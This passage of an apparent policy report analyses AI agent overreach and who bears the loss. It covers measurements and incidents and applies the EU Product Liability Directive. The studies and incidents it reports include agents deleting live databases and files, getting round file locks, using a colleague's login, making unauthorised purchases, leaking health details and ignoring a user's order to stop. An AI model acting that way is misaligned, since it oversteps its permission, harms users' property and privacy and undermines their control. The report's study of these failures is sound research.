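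SNARE's overall rate also needs careful reading because the researchers designed SNARE to find overreach. After each batch of runs, a program estimated which kinds of scenario triggered overreach most often and sent more of the remaining runs there. The scenarios also added pressure, such as a claim that the work was urgent. The steering may have had a limited effect, since 360 of each pair's 500 runs went to covering every kind of scenario and the trigger rate did not rise in later rounds. Even so, Qu and colleagues describe their figures as rates at which they could elicit overreach, so the figures don't mean that one in five ordinary requests goes wrong.

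### Why a share of variation is not a share of fault

SNARE found that the framework explained 56.1% of the variation in overreach, the model 20.8% and the interaction between them 23.1%. It would be wrong to divide responsibility for a loss in the same way, with 56.1% for the product builder and 20.8% for the model developer, as the following invented example shows.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Framework average |
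|---|---|---|---|
| Framework A | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Framework B | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Model average | 15% | 25% | 20% |

The four rates differ from the overall average of 20% by 10, 10, 0 and 20 points. Squaring those differences and adding them gives 600, the total variation. If each pair had its framework's average, the rates would be 10%, 10%, 30% and 30%, and the same sum would be 400. The framework therefore explains 400 of the 600, or 67%. Doing the same with the model averages gives 100, or 17%. The remaining 100 is the interaction, which exists because Model 2 is worse than Model 1 only in Framework B. SNARE applied the same idea using a related measure suited to yes-or-no outcomes.

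Without Framework A in the comparison, the remaining rates are 20% and 40%, and the model explains all the variation between them. Framework B and any fault in its design are unchanged, so the share of variation attributed to the model depends on which other products are in the table.

The real data show the same pattern. When the squared-difference method is applied to SNARE's 20 published rates, the framework's share is about 57%, close to the official figure. Without OpenHands, the framework's share falls to about 9% and the model's rises to about 50%. Much of the headline result therefore comes from OpenHands, the framework whose ranking depends most on how the researchers scored it.

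Differences between products can't reveal the effect of a cause they all share. If all four frameworks let agents delete files permanently without asking, that design choice would explain none of the difference between them, even though an approval prompt might have prevented most of the deletions. The percentages also describe differences between average rates over thousands of runs, whereas a claimant lost photographs in one particular run. And fault depends on what a company should have done, which can't be determined by measuring variation.

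### How much depends on the situation

Lim and Neo took a more realistic approach in November 2026. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another AI model play the user from that point, steering the work towards one of three situations. They tested three models in all three situations for every session, a total of 900 audits. An AI judge rated the continuations about as lifelike as the original sessions. Realism matters here because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

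Most of the overreach was mild. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models' average scores lay between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven audits in ten received the lowest score. Changing the situation moved a model's average by 0.47 to 0.67 points, while changing the model within a situation moved it by 0.43 at most. The difference was much clearer in how often the behaviour in question occurred:

| Situation | Behaviour | Audits in which it occurred, by model |
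|---|---|---|
| A colleague's login is within reach | The agent uses it | 1–6% |
| The user only asks questions | The agent changes files | 6–31% |
| A file the agent needs is locked | The agent tries to get round the lock | 87–94% |

A lock can look like a technical fault, so the high figure for locked files doesn't mean that the agents ignored a known prohibition. When the researchers repeated the audits with a written rule against changing locked files, two of the models stopped trying to get round the lock. The third, Kimi K3, tried less often, but still did in 13 of 100 audits. The instruction and the model therefore both affected the agents' behaviour.

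The audits in which the user asked a question most resemble the calendar case, where the user also wanted information and got a change. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of these 100 audits, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 15. Some users would not have minded the changes. A person who checked ten of these audits disagreed with the automatic judge on three, each time because the agent had edited only comments or notes.

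### Measurements on shopping, email and browser agents

Fewer studies cover the tasks consumers give agents. The broadest, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), turned 44 documented cases of overreach into 286 tasks in areas including personal life, travel, shopping and health care. Each task specified the instruction, what would count as finishing it, and which actions lay outside it. Across 6,864 runs with four models in three frameworks, agents overreached 19.2% of the time. This rate is close to SNARE's 19.51% by coincidence, as the two studies used different tasks and scoring rules.

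Here, average rates varied more between models (15.4% to 23.7%) than between frameworks (18.1% to 19.7%). The frameworks may have differed little partly because Zhang and colleagues left the forbidden action possible in every run to see whether the agent would take it. This removed one of the main differences between real products, which is what they block. The result is therefore better evidence about the instructions and working methods built into frameworks than about permissions.

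Agents did not become noticeably more careful when more was at stake. In matched pairs of tasks, they overreached in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause direct harm and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be chance. Ordinary pressures led to more overreach than planted malicious instructions did (23.5% against 17.6%). Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference. Agents overreached less often in runs where they consulted the user before finishing (14.0% against 21.6%), though the simulated user always refused out-of-scope proposals, and real users may not.

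In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people to play shoppers and say when an agent could buy without checking. They then gave 16 models the same simulated decisions about clothes and hotels. When a person had not authorised an automatic purchase, the models bought anyway between 39% and 87% of the time. The rates are high partly because the models' instructions said that the user did not want interruptions unless they were necessary. The people also disagreed about when an agent should check, so some purchases that count as overreach for one shopper would suit another.

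When an item cost 20% more than the user's stated maximum, the models bought it in only 0.4% of cases. They responded much less to softer information, and bought 89% of the time when told that the item was a poor match for the user's taste. In the subscription case, "$38" gave the price of the ink but did not clearly limit total spending. An instruction to spend no more than $38 in total, including future charges, might have prevented the membership, if an agent on a live website treats a limit as these models did in a single simulated decision.

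Two smaller tests concern private information. *SPILLage* (2026) gave three commercial browser agents ten shopping requests full of personal details. Perplexity's Comet several times pasted private text, including health details, into outside search boxes, while Brave's agent and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas did not. The products differ in both model and framework, so the test can't show which was responsible. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) kept the model the same and changed the agent's standing instructions. With a faulty set of instructions, an email agent drafted a message disclosing medical information in two of three runs. With a repaired set, it did so in none of three runs and still finished the task. Three runs are very few, but the test illustrates that not all instructions come from the user, and a fault in those the product adds belongs to the product.

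### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups. Cursor was running a Claude Opus model, which a different company had made. Jer Crane of PocketOS, whose account Qu and colleagues cite, reported that the deletion took nine seconds. The business loss was far larger than any in the three invented cases, but the incident shows how several safeguards can fail to stop one action.

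According to that account, the agent was working on a migration, which moves data or systems from one setup to another. This requires some changes to a database, so the request was broader than a lookup. The model produced a destructive command, and Cursor ran it without asking anyone to confirm. The backups were on the same storage volume as the database, so they were lost too.

Each of these facts was necessary for the full loss. A different command from the model would have left the database alone, a confirmation prompt would have given someone the chance to refuse, and backups kept elsewhere would have limited the harm to an interruption. Because the full loss required all of them, we can't assign each a percentage of the causation. Each company can truthfully point to a failure by another, but that doesn't excuse its own. Crane's account gives the customer's side, and a fair judgement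 would also need the logs and settings.

Qu and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. The deletion destroyed more than 1,200 records about executives. A clearer instruction might not have prevented it, and it would be hard to blame the user for leaving the limits unstated.

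### Tracing a single change

The log should show what the model proposed, what the framework did with the proposal and which instructions were in force. An investigator should then rerun the task on copies of the files or accounts, changing one thing at a time. They could put a different model into the same product, keep the model but block the harmful tool, or add a sentence to the instructions stating the limit. If the unrequested change no longer occurs, the altered element made a difference. One rerun isn't enough, because agents vary from run to run. The email agent with faulty instructions behaved properly in one of three attempts, and anyone who had seen only that run would have concluded that the instructions weren't at fault.

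Users can rewrite their request and try again, but they usually can't swap the model or inspect the framework's hidden instructions. The companies can do both. So when a user can't identify which layer is responsible, the reason may be lack of access more than a weak case.

In the photo case, the request didn't say how to treat duplicates, the model mistook 140 unique pictures for copies, and the framework deleted them permanently. If the framework had moved them to a recovery folder instead, the model's mistake would have been a nuisance but wouldn't have led to a €380 bill, so the framework is the most promising place to start. In the subscription case, the first thing to check is whether the agent's checkout step showed the membership to the model as an optional extra. If it did, the model accepted the offer without a reason. If the framework hid the offer or ticked the box automatically,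 changing the model would probably have made no difference.

The calendar change is the hardest to blame on the user, who asked only for information. The model must have treated the request as a reason to act, and the framework must have allowed it to edit the calendar or send messages. With read-only access, no model could have made the change.

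## Weighing the user's approval and supervision

A company facing a complaint about an unrequested change can reply that the user clicked "approve", or could have watched the agent and stopped it. Even in the calendar case, where the user asked only for information, the user might have clicked yes to a prompt such as "Update calendar to continue?" Someone who agrees to a clearly described extra change has authorised it, but someone who clicks through a vague prompt may only have wanted the task to finish.

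### Why people supervise automation badly

The difficulty of supervising automated systems predates AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial control rooms where designers automated whatever they could because they thought human operators unreliable. The operators were left with the tasks nobody had worked out how to automate, including watching the automatic system for faults. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments to argue that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators copy readings into a log to keep them alert, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are", just as they can click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

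Bainbridge saw a more serious difficulty in checking the computer's decisions. A plant installs the computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, then expects the operator to confirm that its decisions are correct, which she calls an impossible task. Some users of consumer agents face the same problem. A person can't compare thousands of holiday pictures as fast as software can, so requiring them to confirm that the duplicates are duplicates gives them back the work they delegated. But users need no technical skill to decide whether they want a $9.99 membership, and they know that better than the agent does. Approval therefore deserves more weight when users are saying what they want than when they are verifying the agent's work.

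In 1997 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people go wrong with automation. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, *disuse* is relying on it too little, and *abuse* is when designers or managers automate a job without regard for the people who must supervise the result. Over-reliance is a predictable response to a system that nearly always works, even though "misuse" sounds like the user's fault. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring effectively once the automation had run acceptably for a long time. A builder whose agent gets 95 steps in 100 right should likewise expect customers to be paying little attention when it gets the other five wrong.

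Even an attentive user may be unable to step in. The agent in the PocketOS case took nine seconds to delete a live database. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. The argument that a user "could have watched" holds only if the agent showed the step in time and would have obeyed an order to stop.

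### How blame settles on the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb blame, but that this protects the technology at the operator's expense. In 1979, headlines blamed human error after operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, even though the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout.

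Elish finds a similar pattern after the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. American coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors on that model. US regulations make the pilot in command the "final authority" over an aircraft that software flies most of the time. Anthropic promises users of its agent that "You keep the final say", which would put them in a comparable position if a company later cited such a promise as a reason not to pay. Elish's closest example to an approval prompt is a feature Tesla proposed in 2015, in which the car would choose to change lanes and the driver would "sign off" by clicking the turn signal.

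Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but she objects to accounts that stop there. She also describes a case in which the blame did not fall on the operators. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and its technicians could not see that anything was wrong. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

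Elish's account relies heavily on news coverage of sudden disasters, and a lost folder of photographs won't attract any. She also observes that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights, which applies more directly to small losses. For example, a user who remembers clicking "approve" may never ask for the €380.

Blame can also fall on the software. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, describes the reverse of the crumple zone, in which the model takes the blame, at least in how people explain the failure, and the people and institutions behind it are protected. One example is the agent that told a law professor it had deleted his files through its own "carelessness". If a complaint stops at blaming the user or the software for carelessness, nobody has examined the company's choices.

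### The responsibility gap and its critics

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that sometimes nobody can be held responsible for what a machine does. On the traditional view, operators are responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, because they can control it. But the manufacturer or operator of a machine that learns can't, in principle, predict what it will do, so Matthias concluded that they can't be morally responsible or liable for it. He argued that society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

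In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think Matthias identified only one of several problems. The table lists their four gaps, with examples based on this report's cases.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody can fairly be blamed, because nobody intended, foresaw or controlled the harm | The user, the engineer and the manager each have a good excuse for the lost pictures |
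| Moral accountability | People can't explain their own conduct to each other | The patient can't tell the dentist why the appointment moved |
| Public accountability | Citizens can't get an explanation from a public body | A public clinic's own agent cancels the appointment and nobody can say why |
| Active responsibility | The people who design or use AI lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | A product team counts completed ink orders but never checks for unwanted memberships |

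They add that none of this requires a machine that learns. Large organisations have always been able to spread a decision over so many people that each has an excuse. An approval prompt can add two more excuses, because the user can say they relied on the product and the company can say it relied on the user's click.

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Somebody chose to build the agent, give it a delete tool and sell it. The seller could predict that some pictures would disappear, even if not which ones. Some philosophers go further and argue that many people are responsible. This argument fits consumer agents well because Moonshot AI, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published reports of their own models overreaching, so they can't say that the type of risk surprised them.

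Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the denial "deflationism" and object that it underestimates how much AI disrupts blame and how easily designers can avoid accounting for their actions. They have a point about individuals, since it may be impossible to say which engineer at a large company deserves blame for the 140 pictures. But if strict liability applies, a user who wants €380 doesn't need to identify that engineer. The payment would not close the other gaps, and the two philosophers warn against "legal solutionism", which overlooks how moral and social practices must change along with the rules.

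*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Much of the difficulty in a small claim is epistemic, meaning that it concerns knowledge. Somebody is responsible, but the user can't see the logs that would show who.

### Measuring what the user contributed

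If several parties share responsibility, it would help to know how much the user's supervision affected what happened. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to calculate this:

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

*Z* is the outcome, here whether a proposed action goes ahead. *Y* is everything on the software's side, including the information it gathered, its analysis and the action it selected. *H*(*Z*) is the *entropy* of the outcome, a measure of uncertainty calculated as −Σ *p* log₂ *p* over the possible results. It is 0 if the result is always the same and 1 for a fair coin toss. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. The ratio of *H*(*Z* | *Y*) to *H*(*Z*) is 1 if the software's side does not help to predict the outcome, which means the human determines it, and 0 if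 the software's side determines it completely.

Suppose an agent sends a user 100 approval prompts, 5 of which propose overreach, and nothing on the agent's side distinguishes those 5 from the rest. A user who reads every prompt refuses the 5. The entropy of the outcome is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.286.

Knowing the agent's side does not reduce that uncertainty, so the ratio is 0.286 / 0.286 = 1, and the user bears all the causal responsibility under this measure.

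A second user approves everything. The outcome never varies, so there is no variation to divide between human and machine. Both entropies are 0, and the ratio, 0/0, is undefined. The natural reading is that the user contributed nothing. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, explain that a score of 0 means the same outcomes would have occurred without the human, as they would have here.

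The result changes if the agent marks some prompts as unusual. Suppose it marks 10, including 4 of the 5 that overreach. A careful reader still refuses the same 5, made up of 4 of the 10 marked prompts and 1 of the 90 unmarked ones. The remaining uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.971 + 0.9 × 0.088 ≈ 0.176.

| What the user does | Entropy of the outcome | Entropy left once the agent's side is known | User's share |
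|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 100 unmarked prompts, refuses the 5 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 1 |
| Reads 100 prompts, 10 of them marked, refuses the 5 | 0.286 | 0.176 | 0.62 |
| Refuses the 10 marked prompts, approves the rest unread | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

Douer and Meyer's example is a weapon system that classifies targets and needs a human's authorisation to fire. They show that a rational operator's share of responsibility falls as the software gets better at telling targets from harmless objects. In their calculations, the share drops below 20% once the software is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and is close to 0 once it is more than three times as sensitive. If timing is ignored, the share is the same whether the operator must authorise each attack or can only abort it. Approving an agent's action and failing to stop it may therefore differ less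 than they appear to, although a user who has only seconds to stop an agent is clearly worse off than one whose agent waits for approval.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants sorted ambiguous items into two categories with help from systems of varying ability. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the participants' actual influence on the results and with their own ratings of that influence. The exception was participants who were bad at the task but had a much better system to help them. They relied on it too little and took on more responsibility than was optimal. Participants were rating their own contribution, and an outsider deciding whom to blame for a loss might judge differently, especially after reading that the user clicked "approve".

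### What the measure leaves out

A user who refused five unmarked prompts at random would also score 1, because the measure counts any influence on the outcome, good or bad. It also treats all outcomes alike, so a permanently deleted picture counts the same as a reminder moved by ten minutes. And it doesn't account for the product builder's decisions about how many prompts to send and what they would say.

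Another limit of the measure is that a supervisor who lazily approves everything has less causal responsibility than a conscientious one. To avoid the absurd conclusion that laziness is an excuse, Douer and Meyer separate causal responsibility from *role responsibility*, the duties a person has been given. A low score therefore doesn't excuse a user who had a fair duty to check and a real chance to do so, but it does undermine a company's claim that the user's approval was a working safeguard.

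The measure is also an average over many decisions and assumes that behaviour stays stable, which it won't if the user tires. Douer and Meyer's 2023 paper offers two other measures for single events. One compares how much the person's judgement relied on their own observations with how much it relied on information from the software. If the user had only the agent's message "Ready to finish your order" to go on, their share of the information is 0.

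The other asks how reasonable the choice was:

reasonableness = *e*^(*U*(chosen) − *U*(best)),

where *U* is the expected benefit of an option, given what the person knew. Suppose checking an order takes two minutes, which the user values at $0.50, and always reveals a hidden membership that would cost about $40. If the user has reason to think that 1 order in 100 hides one, approving without checking has an expected cost of $0.40. That is the better option, so it scores 1. If the rate is 5 in 100, the expected cost is $2 and the score falls to *e*^(−1.5), or about 0.22.

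The score depends on the unit of money. With the same sums in cents, it becomes *e*^(−150), which is practically 0, so it means little until somebody justifies the scale. The idea is still useful, because it bases the user's score on what they knew at the time. In one of the paper's examples, a person overrides an alarm that turns out to be right. The decision still scores 1 because, given all the evidence, the chance of a real problem was only 8%.

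Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, doubt that anyone can separate human from machine contributions. They would replace inquiries into causation with strict or no-fault liability. Their argument is persuasive for a long exchange in which user and agent reshape a plan together, but a single approval is easier to isolate, because the log can show what the agent proposed, how the prompt was worded and when the user clicked.

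### What users do when an agent asks

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* provides figures for ordinary consumers. In August 2026, 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the 10 actions that an AI reviewer passed to them, which included all 7 that overreached. A third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

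| Overreaching action | Approved when deciding every action | Approved after AI review | Approved when the user's own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
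| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Participants who decided on every action approved 94% of the steps the task required but only 40% of the overreach, so they were not clicking blindly. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, probably because it seemed helpful. Informed approval like this is permission, even though the original request didn't include the call.

Other results make it harder to treat each approval as the user's settled wish. Participants in the group that wrote rules received 56 prompts about actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. This group also blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided every action, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes. Their approval rate isn't strictly comparable with the other groups' rates because they saw only the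 prompts that their own rules triggered. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is poor evidence of how well a user supervised the agent.

Fewer prompts did not lead to more refusals. People who decided on all 18 actions averaged 7.9 seconds on each, while those who saw only 10 averaged 12 seconds but approved slightly more of the overreach. But 18 prompts are probably too few to wear anyone out, and the participants had no real money or files at stake.

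*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same 80, the prompt was uninformative, for instance because it showed a short command that looked routine but ran whatever code a file contained. The reports can't be used to estimate how often such settings cause trouble, because users would rarely report a session that went well.

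As users gain experience, they may approve actions more often without being better informed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. This weakens Frankfurt Kurnit's suggestion that a user who repeatedly lets an agent do a type of task may have implicitly authorised it. The consumer experiment can't settle the matter because each participant completed only one session of about 11 minutes.

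A single approval may also cover more than the step on the screen. Some coding agents let users approve an action once or grant wider permission for a whole session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes session-wide permission as a single grant made at the start. A log may therefore record the user's approval at 9:00 but no later decision by the user about a deletion at 9:40.

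### When an approval should count

This evidence supports holding users responsible for a change they approved if the prompt named the specific effect, appeared before the change, was rare enough to be read, and offered a real alternative.

An agent that asks "Finish order?" has not told the user about the membership, as it would have by asking "Join for $9.99 a month until you cancel, on top of $38 for ink?" The photo case is harder. A user who approves "Permanently delete all duplicates?" accepts the permanent loss of the duplicates, but not of the 140 unique pictures. Whoever built or supplied the agent remains responsible for its mistake about those pictures.

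The approval prompt also has to come before the change. If the dental practice has already given the original slot to someone else, "I moved your appointment. OK?" only reports a change the user can't undo. Clicking OK shows at most that the user accepted the new time, which does little to settle who should bear the €60 fee.

No study here establishes how many prompts are too many, but an assessor can look at the log. If a user approved 100 detailed prompts at one-second intervals, the assessor can safely conclude that the user was not reading them. The company that built the product could have concluded this from the same data, which makes it harder for the company to rely on the hundredth click as evidence of approval.

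A real alternative lets the user refuse the extra and still get the task done. A prompt that offers only "accept membership" or "cancel order" doesn't provide one if the shop would have sold the ink without the membership. The agent must also abide by the refusal. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set.

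If an approval prompt never named an effect, the user's approval should carry no weight for that effect, however few prompts there were. Too many prompts weaken an approval but don't cancel it, particularly if the user clearly read the one in dispute. Similarly, where a court can reduce compensation for the user's own fault, a failure to watch the agent should count against the user only if the agent showed the step in time and the user had a working way to stop it.

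### The case for leaving some risk with the user

Users who switch off approval prompts save about 13 minutes per 100 prompts, at 7.9 seconds each. Some of the users in the file reports knew the danger and accepted it to save that time. If companies had to cover every resulting loss, they might withdraw the autonomous mode or raise prices for everyone, including customers who keep the prompts on. The user is also the only person who knows that a folder holds the sole copies of the holiday pictures, and can often back them up easily.

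These are good reasons for users to bear some losses, such as those from small errors that the product builder described in advance, but not every loss. Users can tell from a setting labelled "work without interruptions" that the agent won't ask, but not that it may delete files beyond recovery. The product builder also decided that the alternative to this setting would be hundreds of prompts.

Switching off prompts also accounts for only part of the harm, because participants who saw every action still approved 40% of the overreach. If the user with 100 prompts had behaved as they did, reading the prompts would have stopped about three of the five overreaching actions. The estimate is rough, since people refuse some kinds of action much more readily than others, but it shows why a company can't assume that the user would have prevented the loss by reading the prompt.

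The user should bear more responsibility if the product offered a safer mode that was practical to use, explained what the autonomous mode could do, and had already made a similar mistake that the user saw and ignored. In the photo case, a user who chose automatic permanent deletion after a clear warning and declined a free backup would have a weak claim to the full €380. In the subscription case, choosing an autonomous mode for shopping does not mean the user wanted a monthly charge. But the user should subtract any benefit they kept from their claim. If the membership saved them $6 on delivery, the loss in dispute is $33.96.

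## Claiming under the EU Product Liability Directive

A consumer in the EU who loses something through an unrequested change may be able to claim compensation without showing that anyone was careless. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024), officially Directive 2024/2853, sets these strict liability rules and replaces a law from 1985. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered a type of damage the Directive lists, and that the defect caused the damage. Only people can claim, so a company that loses its files cannot use the Directive.

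A directive instructs the EU's member states to pass matching national laws, so the user in the photo case would sue under German or Lithuanian law, for example. Those laws cannot be stricter or more lenient than the Directive except where it allows, so most of the answer is in its text. The numbered articles are binding. The recitals before them explain what the lawmakers intended. Courts use the recitals to interpret the articles but not to override them.

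### Which agents the new rules cover

Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product, as Januschewsky (2026) recounts in *Neue Produkthaftung* on his Austrian technology blog. Article 4 settles this by listing software as a product, and recital 13 clarifies that this applies whether people install the software or use it online. AI agents offered free of charge also count if a business supplies them.

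The main exception is open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, such as a hobbyist's agent in a public code repository. Supplying software in exchange for personal data counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only for purposes such as improving security. If a company builds a volunteer project into its own agent, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in the project's code.

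Recital 13 also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. This could matter for agents because they give advice as well as act. If an agent reports that a folder contains only duplicates and the user then deletes it, the company can argue that the user relied on information. The company can't make that argument if the agent deletes the folder itself.

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The published text originally gave 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May. Without the correction, a product released on 9 December would apparently have fallen under neither law, because the old law continues only for products released before that day.

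The 1985 rules still apply to older products. They don't compensate for lost data, and they exclude the first €500 of any property damage. The €380 claim in the photo case would fail for both reasons.

Many agents that people use in 2027 will have launched before the cut-off and changed many times since. If a company launched its photo assistant in March 2026 and the assistant deletes the 140 pictures a year later, the old rules would seem to apply, because "placing on the market" means the first supply in the EU. But under recital 40, if an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the modified product counts as supplied on the date of the modification.

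Product safety rules may define what counts as a substantial change. If they don't, a change is substantial under Article 4 if it both alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

An update in January 2027 that let a search-only photo assistant delete files would probably meet both conditions. It is less clear whether replacing the underlying model with a newer one would. The new model may overreach more often, which would increase the risk, but a company whose original risk assessment covered regular model replacements can argue that it foresaw the change. Oddly, the company that planned further ahead would then stay under the old, more lenient law for longer. Under the looser test in Recital 39, a changed risk profile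 is enough, but a recital can't remove a condition that the article imposes.

Users who sign up after the cut-off could also argue that the new rules apply because the company first supplied the software to them when they opened their accounts. Each kettle reaches the market separately, so one that leaves the factory in 2027 falls under the new rules even if its design dates from 2020. The company could reply that its software is a single product that has run on its servers since 2026. The Directive's definitions allow either reading. The law firm Wolf Theiss, in its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), expects court decisions clarifying the new rules to take some time.

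### Which losses count

Article 6 contains a closed list of damage, and a user who suffers something on it can recover all the material losses that result. The list covers:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that the owner uses only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

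Pure economic loss is not on the list, and recital 24 confirms that it does not trigger liability by itself. The claim in the subscription case therefore fails, even for a user who lives in the EU. The membership cost $39.96 but left the user's property and files as they were, and a larger charge would not change the result. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French trade publication ActuIA, likewise describes sellers of agents as liable for injuries and destroyed private data but not for lost money. Recital 24 also excludes privacy infringements. If an agent reads bank records without permission, that may break data protection law, but the user has no claim under the Directive for the intrusion.

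The €60 late fee in the calendar case is also lost money, so a claim for it fails unless the user can connect it to damaged data. The claim for €380 in the photo case is much more likely to succeed, because Recital 20 gives the example of files deleted from a hard drive and includes the cost of recovering them.

The pictures must be for private use, and the rule is stricter for data than for objects. A laptop used for both work and leisure qualifies, but a file used for both does not. The directive's stated reason for this difference is the risk of too many lawsuits. The law professor who lost his syllabus and lecture notes, which were for work, would have had no claim for them, however clear the defect.

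If the user in the photo case had put one of the 140 pictures on a business website, that picture would no longer count towards the claim. If the recovery firm charged by the picture, the claim would fall by €2.71. If it charged a flat fee for scanning the disk, the user would have had to pay the same amount to recover the other 139, so the user should still be able to claim the full €380. Article 6 depends on how the owner uses the data, not on where the owner keeps it, which answers any argument by the company defending the claim that one business picture makes the whole folder professional.

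Under recital 20, a user who loses data may have suffered no material loss if they have a backup, can download the files again or get them back from the company. A user who pays a data recovery firm without first checking the product's deleted-items folder may therefore struggle to claim back the fee.

The user could receive €380 if the pictures are restored, but may receive less, or even nothing, if they are permanently lost. Holiday pictures have almost no market value, and Article 6 leaves compensation for non-material losses to national law. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such compensation may continue to vary between countries.

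Countries also decide how to calculate compensation. The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a bill sent to parliament in February, would let a claimant demand the money needed to restore lost data instead of having the manufacturer restore it.

### When an unwanted edit corrupts data

The Directive doesn't define "corruption" of data. In computing, the word usually describes data that has become garbled or unreadable, and the German bill's wording, which translates as "destroyed or damaged", fits that narrow reading. On a wider reading, an edit that leaves data readable can also corrupt it by replacing correct information with wrong information, as when an agent overwrites an aunt's phone number in an address book with a plumber's.

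The wider reading fits the aim of protecting the value of digital possessions, since the owner has lost the number either way. But it could turn every clumsy edit into a product liability claim, and lawmakers excluded mixed-use data to limit the number of claims. A reasonable compromise would be to ask whether the edit overwrote something that the user can't get back for free. An agent that saves cropped pictures over the only originals would meet this test because the parts it cut off are lost, while one that adds a caption in a separate file would not. If the product keeps earlier versions, the dispute hardly matters, because a user who can restore the original has no material loss.

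The user in the calendar case could argue that the agent corrupted the calendar and that this caused the €60 fee. The argument is weak because the agent also moved the appointment with the dental practice, so the new calendar entry is accurate, and the fee came from the message to the practice. If the agent had changed only the calendar, the entry would have been false. A user who then turned up at the wrong time and was charged €60 for missing the appointment would have a plausible claim, at least on the wider reading.

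### Whether deleting photographs is a safety failure

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Recital 30 distinguishes safety from fitness for use, so the company in the photo case could argue that its agent was bad at sorting but not unsafe. People usually associate safety with injuries and fires, and the recital mentions protecting health and property but not data.

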